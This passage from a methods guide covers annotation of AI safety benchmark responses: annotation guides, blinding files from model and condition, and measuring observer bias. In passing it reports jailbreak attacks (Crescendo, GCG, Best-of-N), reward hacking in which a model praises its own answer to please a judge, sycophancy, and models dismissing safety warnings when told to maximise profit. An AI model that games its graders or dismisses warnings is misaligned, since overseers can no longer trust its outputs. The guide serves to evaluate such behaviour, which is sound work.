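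Asking two separate questions is more informative when the answers differ. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied requests for help getting round unjust or absurd rules. A language-model judge scored separately whether the model helped and whether it recognised the case against the rule. Models refused 75.4% of these requests but engaged with the case against the rule in 57.5% of them, which a single label for refusal would not have recorded.

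### Where the boundaries fail

Annotators tend to disagree most about the middle labels of a scheme. Wang and colleagues had two people label the same 50 responses and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance and 1 if they agree on everything. Kappa was 0.56 for separating full compliance from all other labels, and 0.69 for separating full or partial compliance from refusal. With only 50 responses, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction, since the second comparison removes any dispute over how complete the help was. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer the broader definition (full or partial compliance) where the boundary is in doubt, but they report both rates.

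Li and colleagues also used full and partial compliance as labels, and their two annotators agreed on all 100 responses. Agreement was probably higher than in Wang and colleagues' study because fewer responses were borderline. Only 4% of the responses in Li and colleagues' full study were partial compliance, compared with 44% of the Crescendo runs. Li and colleagues' annotators were also co-authors who had developed the definitions together, which must have helped, but Wang and colleagues' annotators were co-authors too. Perfect agreement on mostly clear responses is weak evidence of how consistently annotators would apply a definition when an attack produces a lot of partial help.

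Human annotators can also agree with each other but disagree with the judge. Karne gave two annotators the same three definitions as the judge. On the 300 responses, their kappa was 0.95 with each other, but 0.60 and 0.63 with the judge. They matched the judge almost exactly on refusals. Most disagreements were over responses that the judge labeled deflected and the annotators labeled complied, so the judge undercounted compliance. The judge apparently applied a stricter standard for what counts as actionable. Karne chose the 300 responses partly by the judge's label, which probably overrepresented deflections, so overall agreement on the full set may be higher.

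Gupta and Tanwisuth compared their judge's final labels with those of one person who read 105 responses from three leading models. The judge and the person disagreed most often about safe help. The judge agreed on 35 of the 38 responses that the person labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled as refusal, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. Of the other 22, it labelled 15 as compliance, 6 as refusal and 1 as a request for clarification.

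Gupta and Tanwisuth reread the 22 disagreements between the judge and the person with the help of an AI system. The written definition supported the person in 12 cases, including one where the model declined to reproduce a long book excerpt and gave a summary instead. Seven other responses contained information without any visible refusal or limit, which is not enough to count as safe help under the definition. The remaining three were hard to settle without the user's request, which neither the person nor the judge had seen. Because there was only one human rater, the comparison can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first.

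Li and colleagues' judge had a similar weakness. It matched the human labels for compliance on 95 of 100 responses, but it matched them on only 83% of the 77 refusals when labeling whether the refusal came with a worked-out alternative. Confusing an alternative with compliance changes the count of harmful responses, while confusing it with a plain refusal does not, so the guide's examples should focus on the boundary between alternatives and compliance.

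### The uncertain option

Even with a good guide, annotators will be unable to decide how to label some responses. The guide for *DoubtProbe* has no "uncertain" option. Annotators must choose harmful or safe, and when in doubt they must follow the written criteria, not their own preference. This forced choice keeps the whole sample in the analysis and stops annotators from skipping the hard responses. But it also makes guesses indistinguishable from other labels. If both annotators guess "safe", nobody will look at the response again.

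An uncertain option makes the doubt visible. It should mean only that the annotator can't apply the guide to this response, and there are three good reasons for that:

- **The guide is ambiguous.** Two rules conflict, or none of them fits.
- **The annotator lacks the expertise.** The label depends on a technical fact, such as whether a piece of code records keystrokes at all.
- **The text is unreadable.** It is garbled or in a language the annotator doesn't know.

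Annotators should not choose "uncertain" because a response only partly complies. An annotator who can see that an email is half finished knows what the response contains and should apply the rule for unfinished content. Annotators also should not choose "uncertain" because a response distresses them. They should be free to skip it, but the file should record this as a skip. Karne's instruction sheet let annotators leave a row blank either because they couldn't read it or because they wanted to stop, and the researchers could tell which only from a separate note.

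Each uncertain label needs a written reason of about a sentence, which shows whether the guide needs a better rule or the response needs a specialist. The annotator can also add a best guess and a confidence score. The guess lets researchers test later whether the uncertain responses could have changed the result. It should stay in its own column so that the adjudicator who decides these responses knows that nobody has given them a definite label yet. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the rater chose a label for every response, gave a confidence from 1 to 5, copied out a supporting excerpt, wrote a short explanation and could flag uncertainty.

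How often annotators choose "uncertain" varies widely across published studies. Gupta and Tanwisuth's rater used the flag for 1 of 105 responses, and Bin Safi's annotators left 1 of 100 responses unrated on one set and 4 of 93 on another. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, people could clearly label only 132 of the 240 responses in the enriched sample. The rate probably depends more on the sample and the guide than on the annotators' diligence, although some researchers worry that annotators will use the option to avoid work.

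More importantly, an uncertain option can't replace a second annotator, because people don't flag mistakes they don't notice. The rater who flagged only one response in 105 disagreed with the judge on 33, including the flagged one. The rater was sure enough about the other 32 not to flag them, even though the written definitions didn't support several of those labels.

Researchers can also overstate the judge's accuracy if they drop the responses labeled uncertain. For example, if the judge is right on 86 of 90 clear responses and 5 of 10 uncertain ones, its accuracy is 91% on the full set and 96% without the uncertain responses. Uncertain labels also make kappa harder to calculate, because researchers have to treat them either as a third label or as missing.

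The uncertain option is worthwhile for the research group because it has an adjudicator to settle doubtful responses, and some of its audited responses carry a design weight of 16. One wrong guess on such a response would raise or lower the estimated number of harmful responses by 16. A group with thousands of labels and no adjudicator might reasonably prefer a forced choice with several annotators per response.

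### Piloting the guide

Annotators find gaps in a guide by using it. Li and colleagues ran three pilot rounds with 20 to 25 responses each. After every round, the annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement only after the pilots, on a separate set of 100 responses. Timm and colleagues also held a calibration round before labelling, and their annotators then reached a kappa of 0.80 on the 20% of responses that two people labelled. Bin Safi set aside a round of 100 labelled responses because the guide lacked classes that the annotators needed.

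The research group can draw about 30 pilot responses from the 3,600 outside its audit sample. The pilot responses needn't be representative, so the group should look for fiction, disclaimers, truncated text and safe alternatives. The annotators label them independently, under the same blinding as in the audit, and then compare their labels. If a disagreement comes from a missing rule, the group adds the rule and an example to the guide. If one annotator misread the response, the guide can stay as it is.

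Pilot responses must stay out of the audit because the annotators have discussed them, which would inflate their measured agreement. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded their 30 practice responses from the results, along with any response whose text matched one exactly. But the same benchmark request could still appear in both the practice and audit sets, so an annotator might have recalled an earlier decision about it. Choosing pilot responses to requests that don't occur in the audit sample avoids this.

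When the group finds no new gaps in a further round, it freezes the guide by saving a dated copy and using that version for all 400 responses. If an annotator finds another gap during the audit, they label the response uncertain and the guide doesn't change, because a new rule would apply only to the responses not yet labeled. If the protective inverse had come up in a pilot, the guide would have included Bin Safi's ruling on it.

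## Preparing files that hide model and condition

Once the guide is frozen, the research group prepares files of its 400 sampled responses for the two annotators to label. The benchmark's output file lists each response with the model's name, the condition and the judge's label. The annotators' files must omit these three details, but the group must still be able to match them to the finished labels.

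### The procedure

1. Freeze the sample. Save the 400 responses with exactly the text that the judge scored, and don't add or replace any.
2. Give each response a random identifier that encodes nothing about it.
3. Write the key file, which lists the model, condition, judge's label, design weight and original row number for each identifier. Store it with someone who will neither label nor adjudicate.
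4. Remove the model names, conditions, judge's labels and all other metadata by copying only the identifier, request and response into a new file. Add empty columns for the label, the reason for an uncertain label and comments.
5. Shuffle the rows separately for each annotator.
6. Export each file under a neutral name, such as "annotator 1".
7. Check the files before sending them.
8. Lock the labels. When an annotator returns a file, save a dated, read-only copy before anyone compares labels.
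9. Join the two annotators' files to each other by identifier. This doesn't require the key file, so the group can measure agreement and settle open items while everyone is still blind.
10. Unblind, by joining the final labels to the key file.

An identifier only has to be unique and meaningless. Six random consonants, such as HQZFDN, will do. A spreadsheet program leaves them alone, whereas it may turn 12E4 into 120,000 and drop the zeros from 00417. If there are M possible identifiers, the chance that at least two of n responses get the same one is about

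$$P \approx 1 - e^{-n(n-1)/2M}$$

There are 20<sup>6</sup>, or 64 million, possible identifiers made of six consonants (leaving out y). If identifiers are assigned at random to 400 responses, the chance of a duplicate is 0.12%. With four-consonant identifiers, it is 39%. The program that assigns identifiers should reject duplicates at either length.

Copying the needed columns into a new file is safer than deleting the others, because a spreadsheet can contain hidden columns, cell comments and tab names that are easy to overlook. In a small group where everyone wants to label, a colleague from another project can hold the key file. The same person should keep the random seed, the number used to generate the shuffle, because anyone with the seed, the program and the sample list could work out the model and condition behind each row.

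Each annotator gets the 400 responses in a different order because people tire as they work, or become used to harmful text and label it more leniently. If both annotators read the same rows last, they may make the same late mistakes, which would inflate their agreement. Shuffling also spreads these effects over both conditions.

Position can also reveal the model when annotators compare two responses side by side. In *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers chose the more helpful and the more harmless of two responses, shown as A and B, without being told which model version had produced each. In such a design, a computer should randomly choose which response is A for every pair, because workers could learn to recognise the new model if it were always A.

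Before sending the files, the person with the key file confirms that each one has 400 rows and that each identifier appears once, and searches for model names and for the wording of the system prompt. They also count conditions by position to check the shuffling. In the running example, about 140 of the 400 responses come from the condition with the system prompt, so the first 100 rows of a shuffled file should contain about 35 of them. A count below 27 or above 43 would be a reason to check the shuffling program.

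Files can also get damaged while an annotator has them. Sorting one column of a spreadsheet without the others attaches labels to the wrong responses. Karne told annotators not to sort, add or delete rows, because the row identifiers were the only link back to the data. Karne also gave them drop-down menus so that they couldn't mistype a label. Locking every cell outside the label column would be safer than relying on the instruction. The group should also compare the returned text with the frozen text. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous content that safety training leaves hidden inside models, reports such a check, in which all 800 records returned by its two annotators matched their source entries.

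### Two rows before and after blinding

The benchmark's output file might contain these two rows, with the responses described here instead of printed:

| Row | Model | Condition | Request | Response | Judge | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | Model A | Without the system prompt | Write a phishing email from a bank | A complete email with a false link | Harmful | 4 |
| 2731 | Model B | With the system prompt | Write a keylogger | A refusal, then half a program | Not harmful | 16 |

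One annotator's file would show them like this:

| Identifier | Request | Response | Label | Reason if uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TKWBRM | Write a keylogger | A refusal, then half a program | | |
| HQZFDN | Write a phishing email from a bank | A complete email with a false link | | |

The key file matches HQZFDN to row 0412 and TKWBRM to row 2731, and it contains everything left out of the annotator's file. That includes the design weight, because a weight of 4 means that the judge called the response harmful.

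### Common mistakes

Suppose the group had kept the row numbers as identifiers, and the run had saved the 2,000 responses without the system prompt before the 2,000 with it. The judge called about 180 of the roughly 260 audited responses without the prompt harmful, compared with about 20 of the 140 with it. Even if nobody told them the order, annotators could notice that most responses numbered up to 2,000 complied and most later ones were refusals, and they would soon expect a refusal whenever the number was above 2,000.

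File order can reveal as much as a sequential identifier. If the 200 judge-positives came first, annotators would find about 75% of the first half harmful and 5% of the second, and the sudden change would show them where the judge's label switched. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models invent facts about their users, shuffled its 400 audited claims to prevent this, and its labelling page had no way to filter them by the judge's label. Grouping rows by condition can reveal the condition in the same way. It may also make annotators less careful, since someone who has read 50 refusals in a row may skim the next one.

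Random identifiers are as easy to make as hashes and avoid two of their problems. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from an input, such as the name "model-A_with-prompt_0731". It looks random, but the same input always gives the same hash. Anyone who can guess the naming pattern can therefore compute the hashes of all 4,000 names in the run in well under a second and match them to the identifiers. Outside annotators are unlikely to try this, but researchers who label their own data already have the names. Hashing the response text instead would give identical refusals the same identifier.

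Identifiers in published data often describe the item. A study of the Italian model Minerva-7B lists items such as "v2_fp_001", where "fp" stands for "false premise", the way the prompt presented a falsehood. This was harmless because every prompt appeared under both conditions the study compared. In a jailbreak benchmark, a similar code might identify the attack.

Truncation can reveal the condition when the length caps differ. If the group had capped responses at 512 tokens without the system prompt and 1,024 with it, long responses would break off at two recognisable lengths. Using one cap when generating all the responses is best. Cutting the longer ones afterwards also hides the difference, but the judge must then score the shortened text so that it labels the same responses as the annotators.

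Some models write out their reasoning between opening and closing tags before they answer. If only one of the two models does this, the tags identify it. The reasoning may also mention the system prompt. If the judge scored only the final answers, the group can strip the reasoning from every row with a program. If the judge also read the reasoning, stripping it might remove the passage that the judge called harmful. The group would then have to decide which text the benchmark measures and run the judge again on that text. Clues in the wording of the answer are harder to remove.

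Some files hide the model but show the judge's label. For *Not What, But How* (2026), two annotators received spreadsheets with the judge's label beside each response and marked each label "correct" or "incorrect". This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but the annotators are not blind to the judge's label. The spreadsheets omitted the model's name, but all the responses came from Llama, so there was no comparison between models to protect from bias.

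Annotators can sometimes infer the condition from the mix of rows in a file, even when nothing in the rows identifies it. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), which studied what gets lost when one AI agent hands work to another, two of the researchers labelled outputs without seeing the condition. For one experiment they audited 50 rows per model, and 48 of the 50 came from a single condition. Anyone who knew the sampling plan could have been right about 96% of the rows by always guessing that condition, so hiding the column probably did little to blind the annotators in that experiment. Adding rows from other conditions would have helped.

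*Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how misinformation affects language models, gave its adjudicator a file of 20 rows. It contained ten rows where the first annotator's grade differed from an automated grade, along with ten on which the two human annotators already agreed. The file didn't mark which rows were which, so the adjudicator couldn't assume that every row was contested.

### What to show of the prompt

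The group can show its annotators the full request, because the request is the same in both conditions. It has to leave out the system prompt, because that is what differs between the conditions. Annotators don't need the system prompt to label a response, because knowing that the model was told to decline harmful requests doesn't change what the response contains.

Deciding what to show annotators is harder when the conditions are different jailbreaks. An annotator who sees a string of odd characters after a request will recognise an attack like GCG, and random capital letters suggest Best-of-N. Karne showed annotators only the original request, which hides the attack, and didn't tell them that the model might have seen a reworded version.

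The HarmBench judge also reads only the original request and the response. Giving annotators the same information as the judge makes disagreements between them and the judge easier to interpret, because the disagreements can't come from differences in what each read. *The Personalization Mirage* showed its annotator the same facts and task context that the judge had.

But the bare request can leave out context that the annotator needs. After an attack spread over several messages, the final response may say only "use the second one and double the amount". A response in a cipher is unreadable without the prompt that set up the cipher. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that in fewer than 1% of cases, even human annotators had to rely on context to tell whether a response was harmful, and they labelled those responses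 non-harmful. The share would probably be higher for attacks over several messages.

A workable rule is to show what the compared conditions share and hide what differs. If the group were comparing two defences against one jailbreak, it could print the full jailbreak prompt in every row. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied much the same rule to 120 responses from models at different stages of training. They wanted to know when a model had begun to use a shortcut, such as praising its own answer to please a judge. Their five annotators saw the prompt, the response, the type of task and a definition of the shortcut. Together, the task and the shortcut identified the training run, but annotators couldn't have labelled the responses without the definition. The file hid the training step, the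 reward and the stage of training, which were the subject of the audit.

The context annotators need can also vary within one study. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examined how AI agents with memory reveal personal information. Annotators saw the user's true profile when they checked the study's judges, but not when they rated quality. In both tasks, the researchers hid the condition and the output of the language model that the annotators were checking.

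Sometimes the missing context exists in only one condition, so printing it would reveal the condition. The annotator can mark the response as uncertain, and the person with the key file can write a neutral note for the adjudicator, such as "'the second one' refers to a solvent". Neither the annotator nor the adjudicator then sees the full attack prompt. Writing these notes takes work, and if most responses to an attack depend on earlier messages, the group may have to accept that annotators will know the attack and hide only the model and the defence.

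### The Minerva-7B study

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used blinded annotation to test an intervention on Minerva-7B. Their task was factual correction, but the same file design can be used for harmful requests. They took 25 prompts on which the model had gone along with a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France", even though the right answer was detectable in its activations (the numbers that a model computes between input and output). In one condition, which they call the target arm, they erased the component of the activations associated with the false word and generated a new answer. In a control arm, they erased a random component of equal size.

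They then pooled the 50 new answers and put them in random order. Two people independently labelled each answer as corrected, partially corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct. One annotator came from outside the project and worked from a self-contained form that omitted the name of the arm and the result of an automatic check that searched each answer for the right word. This made the blinding "a property of the file and not of an instruction", so it didn't depend on the annotator ignoring a column, which nobody could have verified.

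Leaving out the automatic check mattered because it could count an answer as corrected when the answer named the right entity but was still false. The researchers also renamed a label on the form from "no regression" to "already correct". The label meant that the original answer had been right, but in an earlier round annotators sometimes thought it meant that the answer hadn't got worse.

One annotator counted 13 corrections in the target arm and the other counted 11. They agreed on whether to label an answer corrected or not corrected for 84% of the answers in that arm. After the researchers reconciled the labels using three written rules, the target arm had 11 corrections out of 25 and the control arm had none.

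The blinding was still imperfect. Labels like "unchanged" and "degraded" require a comparison with the original answer, and the intervention changed 22 of the 25 answers in the target arm but only 7 in the control arm. An annotator who guessed "target" for every changed answer and "control" for every unchanged one would have been right on 40 of the 50. But annotator bias can't explain the main result. Only seven control answers changed, so even a biased annotator could not have hidden 11 corrections among them.

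### The activation-steering study

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a method that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it writes. They applied published patterns for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to two Llama-2 models. Three language-model judges scored the 918 resulting answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

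To check the automated judges, the researchers drew ten questions for each of three behaviours and took both models' answers at steering strengths of −2, 0 and +2, which gave 180 responses. Two volunteers from the university community, who had taken no part in the experiments or the automated scoring, annotated them. Each received the responses in a different random order, without the model, the steering strength, the judges' scores or any other information about the condition. They scored each response on the same scale as the judges and copied out the passage that supported the score.

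The researchers joined the two forms using only a unique annotation identifier. They then confirmed that all 180 identifiers matched and that each identifier had the same behaviour, scoring guide, question and response on both forms. The second check would catch a form in which text had shifted to the wrong identifier.

The two annotators' scores differed by three points or more on 17 responses (9%). These went to an adjudicator, who was one of the researchers but couldn't see the model, the steering strength or the judges' scores. The final score for each of the other 163 responses was the average of the annotators' two scores.

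The annotators' scores were within one point of each other on 82% of the responses, and the judges' scores correlated with the final human scores at 0.93. Because the design was balanced, the researchers could also check whether steering changed the human and judge scores in the same direction. It did in 10 of 12 comparisons between steered and unsteered answers.

In the balanced design, every question appeared six times in each file, so an annotator who had just read a very sycophantic answer might score a milder answer to the same question too low. Shuffling each annotator's file separately doesn't prevent this, but it makes it less likely that both annotators will misjudge the same response. The research group's random draw from 4,000 responses will also repeat some requests, and the program that shuffles its files could keep rows with the same request at least 20 places apart.

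## What blinding prevents and how it fails

The research group's files omit the condition, the model, the judge's label and the other annotator's labels. Each omission guards against a different bias that would distort a different part of the audit's result.

### Four biases and the fields that block them

| Bias | How it affects a doubtful response | Field to hide | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
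| Expecting a result | An annotator who believes in the system prompt calls the response harmless because the prompt was on | Condition | The measured effect of the prompt |
| Favouring a model or company | An annotator gives a model they trust the benefit of the doubt | Model name | The comparison between models |
| Anchoring on the judge | An annotator sees "harmful" and looks for reasons to agree | Judge's label, and the design weight that reveals it | The judge's measured error rates |
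| Anchoring on another annotator | An annotator adopts a colleague's answer | Other annotators' labels and comments | The measured agreement |

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. *The LLM Effect* (2024), a study of annotators who work with language models, traces the idea to a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

Hiding the model's name doesn't prevent bias from annotators' expectations about the defence, because an annotator with no opinion about either model may still hope that it works. Favouritism towards one model does less damage to the group's main result. If each model supplied half of the responses in each condition, leniency towards Model A would make it look safer than Model B, but the system prompt would still appear to help.

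Anchoring on the judge can be hard to notice. In the running example, people overrule the judge on 50 of the 200 audited judge-positives and 10 of the 200 judge-negatives. If they had seen the judge's labels and accepted a fifth of the ones they overruled, they would have called 160 judge-positives and 8 judge-negatives harmful. The judge's measured precision would have risen from 75% to 80% and its recall from 79% to 83%. But the estimated harmful rate would have risen only from 19.0% to 19.2%, because the lost corrections in the two directions nearly cancel out. The group would overestimate its judge's accuracy and could not detect the error from the overall rate.

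Anchoring on a colleague's labels inflates agreement. If two annotators would disagree on 15 of 100 responses, but one sees the other's labels and switches to match on five of those 15, agreement rises from 85% to 90% even though the annotation guide is no clearer.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Some clinical trials allow expectation bias to be measured directly, because both blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

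They compared odds ratios. The odds of treatment failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. The odds ratio (OR) divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. For each trial, the researchers then calculated a ratio of odds ratios (ROR):

$$\mathrm{ROR} = \frac{\mathrm{OR}_{\text{unblinded}}}{\mathrm{OR}_{\text{blinded}}}$$

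The pooled ROR was 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96. On average, an odds ratio of 0.50 from blinded assessors would become 0.32 from unblinded ones, making the treatment look considerably better. RORs in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so unblinded assessment sometimes made the treatment look worse.

The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, especially the treated patients. They recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treated groups (421 against 649) and 18% fewer in the control groups (563 against 686). In the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of patients would have removed the distortion.

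A few labels could have a similar effect in the running example. Suppose 75% of the judge-positives and 5% of the judge-negatives were harmful in both conditions. The audit would then include 21 harmful responses from the condition with the system prompt: 15 judge-positives with a weight of 4 and 6 judge-negatives with a weight of 16. Together they would represent 156 of that condition's 2,000 responses, or 7.8%. If annotators who expected the prompt to work labeled three of those six judge-negatives harmless, the rate would drop to 5.4%, even though fewer than 1% of the 400 labels had changed.

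High agreement between annotators wouldn't rule out this bias, because two unblinded annotators with the same expectation could agree on nearly everything. In the median trial that reported agreement between blinded and unblinded assessors, they agreed on 78% of patients.

The main evidence against a large effect comes from the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). It covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials on the same question. The researchers compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials in the same meta-analysis that didn't, rather than comparing two assessments of the same patients. For outcomes requiring judgement, they had 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses and found no average exaggeration, with a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) of 1.01 (95% interval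 0.86 to 1.18). They also found none for the most subjective outcomes, where the ROR was 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63).

The two designs have different weaknesses. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessments of largely the same patients, so differences between trials can't explain their result. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may not be typical. For example, researchers may be more likely to add blinded assessors when they already suspect bias.

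MetaBLIND covered far more trials, but unblinded trials can differ from blinded ones in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to blind and may also produce smaller treatment effects, which would hide any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. Blinding may also have failed in some trials that reported it, making the blinded and unblinded groups of trials more alike. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results look similar.

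A modest average bias would fit both results, because their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96. Other reviews found similar results. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) also found no average difference between trials (1.01), but they report exaggerated effects from within-trial comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes, ratings on a scale and the time until an event. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 review, concludes that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, with moderate certainty from within-trial comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes and low certainty from comparisons between trials.

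The within-trial evidence is more relevant to an audit. The group wants to know whether the same person reading the same response would label it differently if they knew the condition, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured something close to that. The size of the bias may differ in an audit. An annotator with a detailed guide and a fixed text has less room for interpretation than a doctor examining a patient, but a researcher labelling the results of their own defence may have a stronger preference about the outcome. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where feasible, and leaving the condition column out of a file is much easier than blinding a surgical trial.

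### Experiments with names and suggested labels

Researchers can measure favouritism by showing an evaluator the same text under different names, and several experiments have done this with language models as the evaluators. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Claude scored its own text 28 points lower when the researchers labelled it as Gemini's, and Gemini gave text labelled "Claude" up to 21 points more.

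The direction of the bias can also depend on the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) collected 25,920 scores from language-model judges. Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when it carried rivals' names, whereas Gemini scored a different text 0.28 lower when it did. Researchers therefore can't measure a model's name bias once and subtract it from its scores on every text.

Labels that name no company can also bias judgments. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), language models judged literary style and favoured writing labelled as human. The bias was between 23.6 and 27.1 percentage points in each of 14 analyses that tested whether a single evaluator was causing it.

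These results are a good reason to hide the model's name from an automated judge. They are weaker evidence about human annotators, who may care less about company names or favour different companies.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides more direct evidence that people anchor on a machine's label. Crowdworkers did so when a language model suggested labels for a deliberately ambiguous task. The researchers caution that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence and that specialists might reject more of the suggestions. In *The LLM Effect*, two annotators who worked with a model's labels questioned them at first and found some too broad, but appreciated the time saved.

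None of these experiments used responses to harmful requests, so they can't show how large either bias would be in a safety audit. Anchoring is probably weakest on plain refusals and strongest on partial compliance, where the guide leaves more room for doubt. The experiments also didn't test whether annotators anchor on a colleague's label. Hróbjartsson and colleagues did exclude trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors could see each other's results, because one set of ratings could then have influenced the other.

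### How responses give away their source

Blinding can fail even when the file contains only the request and the response, because some models name themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers asked unreleased models who they were and who had trained them. They used the answers to match 64 models to 10 providers, but could not identify another 14. Chatbot Arena discards votes if a model reveals its identity.

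An audit shouldn't copy that rule. Models may be most likely to name themselves when refusing, as in "As an assistant made by this company, I can't help with that". If so, dropping these responses would remove mostly harmless ones and raise the measured rate of harmful responses. The group can instead use a program to replace every model or company name that identifies the model that wrote the response with the same neutral placeholder, and keep the original text with the key file.

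Style is harder to hide. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a response, using 10,000 responses from each model.

| Responses to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek) | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four open models | 96.3% | 25% |
| The same four, told to write one short paragraph | 93.0% | 25% |
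| The same four, told to write plain text | 91.4% | 25% |
| Four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| One model under two sampling settings | At most 59.6% | 50% |

Formatting such as headings and bullet points helped the classifiers, but most of the information was in word choice. Accuracy hardly fell when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each response, and it stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the text. Rewriting responses to disguise their source would therefore achieve little and could remove the detail that makes a response harmful.

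The opening of a response is especially likely to reveal which model wrote it. For the chat models and the open models, a single token was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. Refusals often begin with a stock phrase, so an annotator who has read a hundred of them may learn that only one of the models apologises. The system prompt can also leave traces in the response. If it includes "decline harmful requests", the model may answer that it has instructions to decline, which reveals the experimental condition rather than the model.

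Classifiers reached these accuracies on answers that models released in 2024 gave to ordinary requests. The accuracies indicate how much information the text contains. Annotators would probably use much less of it, because they haven't studied thousands of labelled examples. A researcher who works with the same models every day may come closer to the classifiers' accuracy.

Someone trying to identify a model can do even better by collecting examples of its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker who wants to move a model up or down a leaderboard can query that model directly and build a classifier that decides whether a given answer to a given prompt came from it. An annotator could do this informally by pasting a benchmark request into a public chatbot and comparing the answers, so the group should ask its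 annotators not to do so.

Recognising the source matters most for half-finished emails and stories, so the group should look for leaks in those responses in particular.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

Papers often say that assessors were blind without showing that they stayed blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a 2026 review of 52 trials, found 18 that relied on ratings by assessors or clinicians. All 18 reported blinding, but five didn't say how they maintained it.

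The usual test of blinding is to ask annotators to guess the condition behind each response and give a reason. The group asks only after the labels have been returned and locked, because asking earlier would encourage annotators to look for clues while they label. The person with the key file then compares the guesses with the true conditions.

About 260 of the 400 audited responses come from the condition without the system prompt, so an annotator who always guessed "without" would be right about 65% of the time. A fairer score averages the annotator's accuracy on responses without the prompt and their accuracy on responses with it. This average is 50% for anyone whose guesses are unrelated to the condition, however often they guess "without".

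Even then, a high score doesn't prove that the blinding failed. If the system prompt works, harmful responses will be more common without it, and an annotator can use that to guess which responses were generated with it. Clinical trials have the same problem, because an assessor who sees a patient recover may guess that the patient received the treatment.

Take the earlier assumption that 75% of judge-positives and 5% of judge-negatives are harmful in both conditions:

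| | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Audited responses | 260 | 140 |
| Harmful | 139 | 21 |
| Not harmful | 121 | 119 |

Suppose an annotator labels every response correctly, with no clue to whether the prompt was used, and afterwards guesses that each harmful response was produced without the prompt and each harmless one with it. The guesses are right for 139 of the 260 responses produced without the prompt (53%) and 119 of the 140 produced with it (85%). The two rates average 69%, even though only the content of the responses influenced the labels.

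The group can reduce this problem by comparing guesses among responses with the same label. Of the 240 harmless responses, 121 come from one condition and 119 from the other, so knowing that a response is harmless hardly helps the annotator guess its condition. If the annotator still guesses 70% of these correctly, well outside the margin of about 6 points around 50%, something else in the text must reveal the condition. The annotator's written reasons may show what, such as a phrase from the system prompt that the group forgot to search for.

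Annotators may also guess the condition correctly because the defence prompt makes refusals firmer as well as more frequent. This clue weakens the blinding, but a correct guess doesn't show that the annotator used the clue when labelling. We can't tell from the guesses alone whether someone inferred the condition from the label or chose the label because they suspected a condition.

To measure the bias, the group could copy the design of the within-trial comparisons and have extra annotators label the same responses with the condition visible. The comparison would need a large sample. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against checking unblinded ratings on a small blinded subset, because such comparisons have too little statistical power. If the bias affected 3% of labels, only three labels would change in a set of 100.

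If the test reveals a leak, statistical analysis probably can't correct the labels. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analytical technique reliably corrects this kind of bias once it is in the data. The group could remove the clue and have new annotators label the responses, or it could report the leak along with the result.

### Scoring with and without the reasoning trace

Researchers can also test how much one field affects the scores by hiding it and scoring everything again. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) did this with the models' written reasoning (the reasoning trace). Eight models each read company documents containing an ambiguous safety warning, such as a rise in workplace accidents. In some trials, the system prompt also gave the model the main objective of maximising profit. Three language-model judges then decided by majority whether each answer had dismissed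 the warning.

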